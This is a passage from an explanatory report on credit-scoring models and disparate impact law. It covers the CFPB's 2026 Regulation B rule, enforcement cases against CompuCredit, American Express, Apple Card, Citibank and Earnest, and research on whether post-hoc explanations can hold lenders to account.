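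An auditor using Datta and colleagues' approach will find the problem if they examine the right part of the model. Any one of the ten signals has a correlation of 0.30 with group, and replacing it with another applicant's changes about 6 percent of decisions. The number of the ten signals an applicant shows has a correlation of 0.71 with group, and replacing all ten with another applicant's changes 30 percent of decisions. Testing one input at a time would therefore make the problem look modest. An auditor who tests groups of inputs would find it, but forty signals have about a trillion possible subsets, so the auditor needs some idea of which signals go together.

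Regulators could run such tests before a lender uses a model. Gillis and Spiess propose testing pricing rules in a controlled environment, which would also allow comparisons between lenders. Loan officers cannot be tested this way because they cannot all decide the same million hypothetical applications. Chockler and Halpern (2021) imagine a bank that brings its model, which may be proprietary, to a regulator for approval. The regulator specifies which variables, such as salary, may affect decisions even though they are correlated with a protected trait, and would have to decide whether to include phone type.

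### The search for a less discriminatory model

When a test finds a gap, the lender can look for another model that predicts nearly as well and has a smaller gap. To see why one may exist, suppose that each of the example lender's signals really does add 0.1 to the log odds of default in both groups. The lender could reduce the weights of the ten signals anyway and adjust the cutoff so that it still refuses about 56 percent of all applicants:

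| Weight of each of the ten signals | Group A refused | Group B refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 45% | 59% |
| 0 | 56% | 56% | 57% |

Halving the weights reduces the gap from 38 points to about 21 and lowers the AUC by less than half a point. The original weights are the most accurate, but small changes to them reduce accuracy only slightly. Removing the ten signals closes the gap and lowers the AUC by about two points. These figures are approximate and come from an invented model, so a real lender might face a better or worse trade-off.

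Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the original model in this example does not commit proxy discrimination, because the signals predict default equally well within each group. But a less discriminatory model is available. Searching for one is useful even when people disagree about what a proxy is, because they only need to measure each candidate's gap and accuracy.

Real searches consider many more changes than this. Developers can train a model to balance accuracy against the difference between groups, or generate many models and compare them. In the FinRegLab project, Blattner and colleagues found that these automated searches worked better than using an explanation tool to identify the inputs behind a disparity and then dropping them. This is more evidence that a list of influential inputs is a poor guide to a group effect, even for an expert with access to the model.

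### What the CFPB changed in 2026

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B recognized an "effects test" for lending. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that adversely affected a protected group if the practice had no legitimate justification, or if a less discriminatory alternative could have served the same purpose. The second condition gave lenders a legal reason to search for less discriminatory models.

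The test had the same origin as the right to reasons. In its January 1976 report, the Senate's banking committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", citing *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in employment law. The committee expected enforcers to look at patterns as well as the reasons given to individuals.

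An executive order of April 23, 2025, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as the law permits (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The CFPB proposed amending Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It issued the rule unchanged on April 22, 2026, effective July 21 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test.

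The rule has an exception for intentional proxies. According to the official interpretation in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if someone chooses or uses it as a stand-in for a protected trait in order to help or hurt people because of that trait. A lender would break the law by choosing phone type in order to turn away Black applicants, but not by choosing it because a computer found that it predicted default, even if all of phone type's predictive power came from race. Federal credit regulation now uses the intention-based kind of definition in Tschantz's survey, which is the hardest kind to apply to a model because a model has no intentions.

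A scoring system must give applicants aged 62 or older at least as many points for their age as it gives any younger applicant. Deducting points for a behavior found mainly among older people could hurt them just as much as deducting points for their age, but under the new interpretation the lender would be liable only if it had intended that result.

The exception could also create a risk for lenders that try to reduce disparities, because it covers an intention to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them. If the example lender halved ten weights because they were hurting group A, someone in group B who was denied a loan as a result could argue that the lender had designed its criteria to favor A. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may estimate applicants' demographics to check for disparities, since other laws would still require such analysis.

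### The arguments about the statute

The CFPB's main argument concerns the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids a creditor to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits. In employment and housing cases, the Supreme Court gave weight to phrases about an action's consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". The CFPB found no such phrase in the Act. In the CFPB's view, the Federal Reserve had relied only on committee reports when it wrote the 1977 regulation, and those reports cannot override the enacted text.

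Opponents reply that "on the basis of" can refer to consequences. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs* itself to describe barriers that discriminate in their operation. Opponents also cite the Act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may distinguish only between degrees of intent, such as purpose and recklessness.

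The hardest precedent for the CFPB is the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*. The court held that two sections of the Fair Housing Act allow disparate impact claims, including one on real estate loans and similar transactions that has no phrase about consequences. The CFPB explains this by pointing to an exemption for appraisers in the same section, which would serve no purpose if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute has no comparable exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but in making it the CFPB concedes that a law can allow disparate impact claims without the phrases it looked for first.

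Lower courts have mostly treated the Act as permitting disparate impact claims, without examining its text closely. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's contrary view.

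The two sides also disagree about how disparate impact liability affects lenders' behavior. The CFPB fears that it leads lenders to consider race when they design policies, and that it discourages innovations that might expand credit, because nobody knows in advance how a new policy will affect each group. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, the American Bankers Association supported the change, telling the bureau that it would encourage prudent underwriting and "discourage arbitrary government enforcement". The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) objected that disparate impact analysis does not require lenders to disadvantage anyone and that the CFPB had given no concrete examples of the harms it described.

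The example lender shows that each side is partly right. In the table above, halving the ten weights raises refusals in group B from 37 to 45 percent because the lender keeps its total number of approvals fixed. Some members of B lose loans because of a change the lender made with the groups in mind, which is what the CFPB fears. But a lender's total number of loans does not have to be fixed. With the same halved weights and a more generous cutoff, refusals would stay at 37 percent in B and fall to about 59 percent in A. The lender would approve 8 percent more of all applicants and have to accept somewhat higher losses. Some individuals in B would still do worse than before, because the new weights rank applicants differently. Whether the change disadvantages anyone therefore depends partly on whether one compares groups or individuals, and partly on how many loans the lender is willing to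 make.

Supporters of the rule also say that the ban on intentional discrimination is protection enough. That argument is fairly convincing for a loan officer who treats two similar applicants differently, but much less so for a model that uses forty weak signals, where there may be no intent to discriminate and nothing in the notices indicates a problem.

### Lawsuits and the laws that remain

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. BLDS analyzes lending data for compliance with discrimination law, and SolasAI makes software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. Because both companies sell these services, they have a financial interest in the old rule, but they can also provide some early evidence of the new one's effects. In the complaint, both say they have lost work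 as lenders buy fewer of these services or stop buying them. If that is widespread, fewer lenders are running the only tests that can find a disparity like the example lender's.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule remains in force while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), written arguments are scheduled to run until January 12, 2027, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

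The Fair Housing Act and state laws still allow disparate impact claims after the change to Regulation B, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). Mortgage lenders therefore have good reason to keep testing their models. The Fair Housing Act does not cover ordinary credit cards, personal loans or installment plans at an online checkout, where behavioral data are most common, so those borrowers would have to rely on state law.

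New Jersey has given the most detail about what its law requires. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a rule that covers home lending, housing, employment, public accommodations and contracting. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on September 3, 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint. State officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending, and that the rule can cover familiar criteria such as credit history and minimum income.

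The association objects that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the business would also have to prove that it could not have achieved its goal in a less discriminatory way. A lender that had never searched for another model would struggle to prove this. The association argues that the safest response would be to make decisions with race in mind, which federal law forbids. It asks the court to strike down the rule as unconstitutional and in conflict with federal law. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the case.

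## What regulators have found and punished

Regulators can obtain evidence that a refused applicant cannot, such as a lender's files, its employees' messages and the model itself. Since 2008, authorities in the United States and Germany have used these powers in a small number of credit cases that bear on lenders' reasons for their decisions. The earliest case concerned credit limits that depended on where people shopped.

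### Credit limits and shopping

CompuCredit, an Atlanta company, marketed credit cards to people with weak credit records. Mailings for its Aspire Core Visa offered a limit of up to $3,250, and the company opened more than four million such accounts. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), CompuCredit then watched how customers used the card and cut some of their limits, often within the first few months. Its scoring model penalized cash advances and purchases from eight kinds of merchant: direct marketers, marriage counselors, personal counselors, tire repair shops, bars and night clubs, pool halls, pawnshops and massage parlors.

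CompuCredit had encouraged some of this behavior. It advertised instant cash as a benefit of the card and told new cardholders to use their credit "whenever and wherever you want". Until early 2005, its mailings did not mention the scoring model. After that, at least one version included the words "behavior scoring" in the middle of a page of small print. Some customers already owed more than their new limit, and CompuCredit charged them a fee for exceeding it.

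The FTC treated all this as deceptive marketing because, in its view, CompuCredit had promoted the card's uses without adequately disclosing that some of them could reduce customers' available credit. The FTC did not charge the company with sending faulty adverse action notices, so it did not need to examine whether any stated reason matched the model.

CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting a violation. The FTC (2008) estimated that customers would get more than $114 million in account credits, and the company also agreed to pay a $2.4 million penalty to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator. The credits reversed fees from several card programs, and the FTC did not announce how much went to people who had lost credit because of where they shopped. The announced terms required clearer marketing but did not forbid the company to score purchases.

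This model was simple enough that the company could easily have explained its decisions. "A purchase at a pawnshop" is a specific reason that a customer can check and act on, but the company did not tell customers about it.

In October 2008, American Express wrote to Kevin Johnson, who ran a marketing firm in Atlanta, that it was lowering his credit limit. One reason it gave was that other customers who had used their cards where Johnson had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express". According to *American Express considers some stores "risky"* (ABC7 News), Johnson had always paid on time, but his limit fell from over $10,000 to $3,800. The company would not identify the shops. *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (The New York Times, 2009) reports that Johnson published the names of all the merchants he had used, hoping that other customers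 would compare them with their own lists and work out which ones had counted against them.

The letter explained why Johnson's shopping mattered, which US rules do not require, but it did not say which shopping mattered. The CFPB's 2023 circular later called for that kind of detail. Without it, Johnson could not check the claim or avoid the shops in future.

The ABC program *Good Morning America* reported on the practice on January 28, 2009. On January 30, American Express said it had stopped using shopping patterns because they confused customers. *'GMA' Gets Answers* (Cuomo and Shaylor, 2009) reported that on the day of the broadcast the company gave its customer service staff talking points defending the policy, then replaced them two days later. American Express maintained that shopping had been a contributing factor but never the only reason for a cut. A spokeswoman told The New York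 Times that the letters "were wrong to imply we were looking at specific merchants", and that the main factor was a customer's debt relative to their resources.

If the spokeswoman was right, American Express had been giving customers an inaccurate reason. It stopped because of a television report, which was possible because the letters contained an odd and fairly specific sentence. A notice that said only "account usage" would probably have attracted no attention.

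### Counting the people affected

Congress asked the Federal Reserve to find out how common such practices were. Its staff surveyed 175 card issuers, including the 100 largest, and made answering compulsory so that issuers with something to hide could not decline. The Federal Reserve Board published the results in May 2010 in its *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits*. Six issuers had cut limits on one of the grounds that concerned Congress during the previous three years, and only two were still doing so in November 2009.

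The table covers the 25 months to November 2009. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Ground for cutting the limit | Cardholders the issuers reviewed | Cardholders whose notice gave this ground |
|---|---|---|
| Type of transaction | 60,431,827 | 124,485 |
| Identity of the mortgage lender | 13,845,518 | 107,777 |
| Identity of the merchant | 13,815,749 | 90,388 |
| Location of the transaction | 5,236,919 | 12,380 |
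| Any of these | | 323,714 |

One of the six issuers looked at the repayment records of other cardholders who had similar credit characteristics and had shopped at the same merchants. Its software used anonymous codes in place of merchants' names, and some of the codes identified individual stores. The Federal Reserve Board did not name this issuer, but the description closely matches what American Express had written to Johnson. If it was American Express, the original letters may have been more accurate than the correction. The company could have truthfully denied having a list of bad merchants while its software still compared customers store by store.

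Other issuers used different signals. One cut the limits of some new cardholders who combined cash advances with purchases at places such as jewelry and electronics stores. Another cut the limits of customers with low credit scores who had not shopped at the retailer affiliated with the card. A customer given that reason could have acted on it by shopping there, but doing so would be unlikely to make them a better credit risk.

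The Board concluded that few people had been affected, but it counted a cardholder only if the adverse action notice listed one of these grounds among its reasons. Notices usually give no more than four reasons, so this method would have missed most of the people affected if the models had used many weak signals.

The difference can be large. Suppose the example lender cuts the limit of anyone with 15 or more signals, and a customer has exactly 15, including a pawnshop purchase. Without that purchase, the customer would have kept their limit. But if the lender picks four reasons at random from 15 equal ones, the purchase has a 4 in 15 chance of appearing on the notice. A survey like the Board's would miss about 73 percent of such customers.

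Issuers told the Board that other information, such as late payments, usually decided the matter. That may well be true, since the models of the time also contained strong conventional inputs. But a company that relied on its own list of top reasons as evidence would believe this whether or not it was true.

The Board could not determine whether the practices hurt minority customers more, because Regulation B bars card issuers from collecting data on customers' race. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, accepted that data might be limited but said the Board could have investigated further, and suggested ways to get closer to an estimate. The Board did not recommend a ban, which it thought could prevent useful innovations. Issuers told its staff that bad publicity had already discouraged them from using the practices.

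### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, an entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then described a similar gap. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, set the limits with an algorithm, and its customer service agent could not explain the difference. The complaints spread quickly as an apparent case of an algorithm discriminating against women.

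The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The department analyzed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, so only that spouse had a record of paying it.

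This result depends on comparing people with equivalent characteristics. If women more often have thin credit records because the household's loans are in their husbands' names, comparing women and men with the same records will not reveal that difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that lawful factors such as income and credit history can carry past discrimination into today's scores.

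The Department also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision about each person who had submitted a discrimination complaint. The bank did so in every case, citing factors such as debts, income, missed payments and the share of available credit in use. The Department considered the decisions consistent with the bank's credit policy. It did not report testing the explanations against the model, so it found that the bank's reasons were lawful and plausible, but not that they had actually determined the decisions.

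The complainants had not received these explanations. Many had been approved but were unhappy with their limits, and the Department noted that the law requires lenders to explain a denial but not the amount or terms of credit they grant. Goldman Sachs had also made new customers wait six months before challenging their limits. Within days of the complaints, it dropped that rule, reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. The speed of the change suggests that the bank could have justified limits other than the ones it first set.

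In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced a program for people they had declined. They sent those they invited a list of steps, such as paying down card debt or clearing an overdue balance, and would approve anyone who completed it. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card. The program is close to the binding counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. It avoids the problem of gaming because the steps make people better able to repay.

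Goldman Sachs also tried behavioral data, letting some applicants with little or no credit history share their record of buying Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple. Those it approved got a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the program after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. An Apple device was a sign of lower risk at the German furniture shop, but it can hardly separate good risks from bad among Apple Card applicants, most of whom already have an iPhone.

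### Invented reasons at Citibank

The clearest case of false reasons involved people rather than a model. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), Citibank employees who manually reviewed store credit card applications suspected applicants of fraud if their surname ended in -ian or -yan, especially if they lived in or near Glendale, California. The employees used the surname as a proxy for Armenian origin, a protected trait, and often denied these applications. The practice lasted from at least 2015 through 2021.

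They could not put the real reason in a notice. In 2016, an employee who had turned down an applicant with such a name asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague offered several, and a second later the employee chose "possible credit abuse". Two years later, another employee asked managers how to document such denials, since the bank could not tell customers that the problem was living in Glendale. Supervisors and trainers had told employees not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

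Congress had expected the duty to explain to deter discrimination, but at Citibank it led employees to hide their real reasons. An applicant who read "possible credit abuse" had no way to connect it with their surname. The CFPB relied on the employees' messages and on a statistical analysis, which showed that Citibank denied these applicants more often than others in a similar position.

The duty to explain still had some value, because giving false reasons was itself a violation. The CFPB ordered Citibank to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to the applicants it had harmed. Citibank also had to monitor employees' messages, train its staff and analyze its manual decisions at least once a year for signs of discrimination. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

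Those obligations lasted less than two years. In its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025), filed that October, the CFPB noted that Citibank had paid the money and taken steps to prevent new violations. It then ended the consent order and waived any alleged failure to comply with it. The bureau did not retract its findings, but the consent order no longer requires Citibank to run the analysis that could show whether the practice has returned.

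Employees who discriminate may leave messages that show it, but a model that had learned to mark down the same surnames would not, and its developers might not know what it had learned. The model would be easier to test than the employees, using pairs of applications that differed only in the surname. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, the employees' deliberate use of the surname would still be illegal, but a lender whose model learned the pattern without anyone intending it would have a much better defense.

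### Models with more than a thousand inputs

The CFPB's examiners can inspect the lenders they supervise without waiting for a complaint. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) described recent examinations of credit card and auto lenders that used machine learning. The bureau does not name the lenders in these reports and generally refers to them in the plural, even when a finding concerns only one.

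At the card lenders, examiners found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White applicants in both approvals and prices. They then used free software to look for alternative models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predict about as well. Models used by real lenders therefore involved the same kind of trade-off as the example lender's invented model. The examiners directed the card lenders to search for such alternatives themselves.

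The auto lenders' scoring models in some cases had more than a thousand inputs, many of them unconventional. The lenders kept any input that their analysis suggested improved accuracy, regardless of how much. They had no adequate process for reviewing inputs for discrimination before adding them to a model. Some had identified which inputs were most predictive of protected traits and kept them without evidence of a clear business reason.

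The examiners also looked at how auto lenders chose the reasons in their adverse action notices. When a refusal was based on a model's score, the lenders had not done enough to ensure that the notices complied with the law. They had not validated that their method of selecting reasons produced accurate results. The CFPB directed them to test and validate the method.

This is the most relevant finding for applicants refused by a complex model, but it is limited. The CFPB found that the lenders did not know whether the reasons were true, but it did not report that any were false. It announced no fines, and when it published the findings, its examiners were still reviewing the lenders' reports on their efforts to validate their methods.

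The CFPB did not specify which tests would be good enough, so lenders have a lot of freedom in choosing them. A lender that selects reasons by baseline Shapley could choose the one test that such reasons always pass, or check its calculations only against its usual reference records, and still have a report to show an examiner. A more informative validation would use several tests and several sets of reference records, and show how often the reasons on the notice changed.

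An applicant who receives four reasonable-looking reasons has no grounds to suspect that nobody has checked them, so finding this problem depended on examiners who were willing to look. The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars that the examiners cited.

### A state settlement with a student lender

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with the lender Earnest Operations (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest had used AI models since 2014 to decide on personal and student loans. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), applications went through a three-stage algorithmic process that included "knockout rules". Such a rule rejects an applicant for a single fact, regardless of the rest of the application.

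The attorney general mainly accused Earnest of failing to reduce the risk that its models would disproportionately harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), the models affected who could get a loan, on what terms and at what price. The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* under the state's consumer protection act, replaces a court order and requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure for its models.

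A knockout rule is the easiest part of an automated system to explain, because a single fact decides the outcome. But someone told which rule excluded them would still not know whether it excluded one group far more often than another.

The case also shows that a state can act against a lending model under its own law, which matters more now that Regulation B no longer has an effects test.

### Unexplained refusals in Germany

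German data protection authorities have fined lenders for failing to explain automated refusals. In May 2023, Berlin's commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros over one customer's credit card application. The bank's software had rejected it based on an online form and data from outside sources. The customer, who had a good SCHUFA score and a high, regular income, asked why. The bank gave only general information about its scoring and refused to explain why it considered this customer a poor risk. The customer then complained to the commissioner.

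In September 2025, Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros in a similar case. The company's automated system had rejected credit card applications from several people with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked.

Both authorities applied the GDPR. The Berlin fine came before the Court of Justice had ruled on what an explanation must contain, and the Hamburg fine came after. Neither authority had to judge closely how good an explanation was, because the customers had received nothing specific to them. A bank that gave four specific but inaccurate reasons would have been harder to catch, since its customers might have believed them.

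The people who complained in these cases noticed a problem because the decision contradicted what they knew about their finances. The German applicants had good credit, Johnson had always paid on time, and the New York State Department of Financial Services observed that the first people to complain about the Apple Card had generally had no trouble getting credit before. Someone with a few late payments who is refused for an unrelated and unjustified reason will probably blame the late payments. An authority that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly from people with good records, even though errors and bad rules may do more damage to people with mediocre ones.

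### Supervision in 2026

US bank regulators also issue guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve replaced their 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The OCC (2026) states that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

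The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the explanation that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still seems to cover conventional machine-learning scorecards that use gradient boosting, which is neither generative nor agentic. It is less clear how a bank should treat a transformer like Nubank's, which is built like a chatbot but scores customers instead of writing text.

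An OCC report in spring 2026 listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, along with validation methods that the industry is still developing, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Regulators planned to ask banks and others how they manage the risks of AI models.

On November 4, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their ordinary business. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI in general. The framework has six pillars and extends to agentic systems, as Jaeger (2026) reported in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use*. It fills some of the gap the April guidance left. Its effect on adverse action notices will depend on whether examiners use it to ask lenders, as the CFPB's examiners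 did, how they know the reasons they give are accurate.

The Federal Reserve's warning about rent and employment records, which PYMNTS reported two weeks later, suggests a stricter approach. But a bank that heeds it has to look for a problem that federal law may no longer require it to fix outside housing.

None of these documents changes what a notice must contain, but guidance does influence whether anyone checks.

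### Who has checked reasons against a model

Companies paid money in five of these cases: CompuCredit, Citibank, Earnest and the two in Germany. The Earnest case was mainly about unequal harm. In the other four, the company's disclosures were missing, too general or false. The authorities could establish this from mailings, correspondence and employees' messages, without working out how a model had reached its score.

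The accuracy of reasons drawn from a model was a central issue only in the CFPB's examinations of auto lenders, and the examiners told the lenders to check it. New York's regulator came closest to checking accuracy itself, but it compared Goldman Sachs's explanations with the bank's policy. Only the Earnest case produced a published finding that the reasons given for a model's decision misrepresented how the model had reached it.

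That is weak evidence that such reasons are accurate, since hardly anyone has tested them. It does suggest that a persistent customer can catch a lender that sends generic reasons or none, while a lender whose software picks four specific but wrong reasons is in little danger unless an examiner asks to see how the software picked them.

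## Holding a decision to account when its reasons stay opaque

A lender chooses how to calculate its reasons for a refusal, and it benefits if they look harmless. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" probably won't pursue the matter, while one who reads "purchases at pawn shops" might call a journalist. Different attribution methods and reference records often produce different reasons for the same refusal, so the lender can get harmless-looking reasons without lying by choosing the combination it prefers.

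In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) conclude from this that post-hoc explanations cannot hold a lender to account. These are explanations that a separate procedure derives from a finished model, such as Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals.

### The adversarial objection

A developer looking for bugs wants an accurate account of the model and has no reason to distort it. A bank's interests differ from those of an applicant it rejects, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. The bank therefore gains most from an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds to do so.

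Bordt and colleagues then ask what explanations are for. People want them to trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation is useless for all of these. In a long relationship, a lender caught giving false reasons would lose the customer's trust, but a refusal is often their only contact.

Their next premise, the most contentious, is that a decision made by a complex model has no single true reason. The model determines the score, but nothing in it determines how to divide the score among the inputs. The lender makes that choice when it picks the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model itself.

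Bordt and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. On a public dataset of German borrowers, a common type of opaque model allowed more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient-boosting model also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. On a medical dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, so a reader cannot tell from a sensible-looking explanation that the model has learned anything.

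Developers can also cheat outright. Many explanation methods test the model on artificial records that resemble no real applicant. Researchers have shown that a developer can change how the model treats those records, which changes the explanations but not the decisions about real people.

An examiner could check for such tricks only with permission to query the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that permission should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly.

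### How far rules can narrow the choice

A regulator could take most of these choices away from the lender by prescribing the attribution method and the reference group, and by requiring lenders to fix their groups of inputs in advance. A lender that departed from the prescribed method would then be breaking a rule instead of making a defensible choice. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, different gradient-boosting programs mostly gave the same leading reason when the references were the same.

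Prescribing a method answers the complaint that the lender picks the reasons, but not the complaint that no single true reason exists. The example lender's 18 signals would still tie under any prescribed method. The lender could also choose among equally accurate models based on the reasons they produce.

Checks by outsiders would help less than one might hope. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a consumer group that collects the decisions and explanations many people received and looks for contradictions. Each explanation is a simple rule that supposedly describes the model for people similar to the applicant, so the group needs data on several such people to test it. The paper proves that the group needs more data as the set of similar people shrinks, and that the amount can become enormous when a model has many inputs.

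Suppose each of the example lender's signals appears independently in 35 percent of applicants, and the lender explains that it refuses people with four particular signals. About 1.5 percent of applicants have all four, so a consumer group could find enough of them to test the explanation. The group would find that the lender refuses about 77 percent of them, compared with 43 percent of all applicants, so the explanation is informative but far from complete. If the explanation listed all 18 of the applicant's signals, only about one applicant in 160 million would match it.

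The proof does not cover Shapley-based reasons, because they do not specify the set of people they describe. This does not help the consumer group, because without that set it would not know whom to compare.

An examiner who can only send queries also depends on honest answers. *XAudit* (2022) suggests that the model's owner could give the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the examiner's queries. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* proposes methods to detect and resist manipulated explanations. Both proposals would make cheating harder, but a lender could still choose the most convenient of several legitimate explanation methods.

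### Evidence that a refusal was wrong

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods with the requirements of several fields of European law, including data protection and product liability. It finds that current methods fall short, especially on correctness.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations for consumers a "regulatory fiction" because a lender can comply formally without telling people anything they can use. Górski would have lenders justify decisions as judges do, by setting out the facts, the relevant provisions and the argument that connects them. Judges can do this without explaining the brain processes behind their decisions. But a judge who relies on an expert cannot just say that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a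 score should be held to the same standard.

The comparison with judges is imperfect. A higher court can test a judge's reasons against the law, whatever first led the judge to them. Lenders have much more freedom to refuse, so a respectable justification is weak evidence of why they refused. Citibank's employees also looked for a justification separate from their actual reasons, which Regulation B forbids. It would be useful for lenders to give a justification in addition to their actual reasons, but dangerous to let them substitute one.

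Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what could show that a particular refusal was a mistake. Suppose an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which conflicts with the applicant's intuition. The researchers prove that even when the intuition is right, the conflict establishes only that the model is wrong about some similar record. Most models make some mistakes, and this one may still be right about the applicant.

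Counterfactuals have the same limitation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that they are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, one of the uses Wachter and colleagues intended for them. A counterfactual includes only a few inputs, so a wrong entry elsewhere in the record can go unnoticed.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects more broadly that anyone who disputes a post-hoc explanation is disputing an approximation, not the model. This criticism is fair to LIME but less fair to baseline Shapley, which a lender can calculate exactly from the model's own scores if the model has few enough inputs.

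According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a lender should, by its own standards, reverse a refusal if correcting a false entry changes the result, or if the applicant supplies relevant evidence the model never saw. They also count disagreement among equally good models as grounds for a challenge. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some people.

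Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is right given the available information. A lender that picked one model at random therefore had at least a 30 percent chance of misjudging this applicant. This does not prove that the refusal was wrong, but it is a good reason to review the decision.

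Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The right to express one's point of view fits new evidence well, but disclosing disagreement among models requires a generous reading of the right to an explanation. They also assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, and do not say who would provide the evidence if it doesn't.

### Models that people can read

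A lender could avoid post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a paper titled *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A common design is the generalized additive model, which calculates

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve showing how one input affects the score. The curve can bend, so income can matter a great deal at low incomes and hardly at all at high ones. The lender can still read off exactly how much each input contributed.

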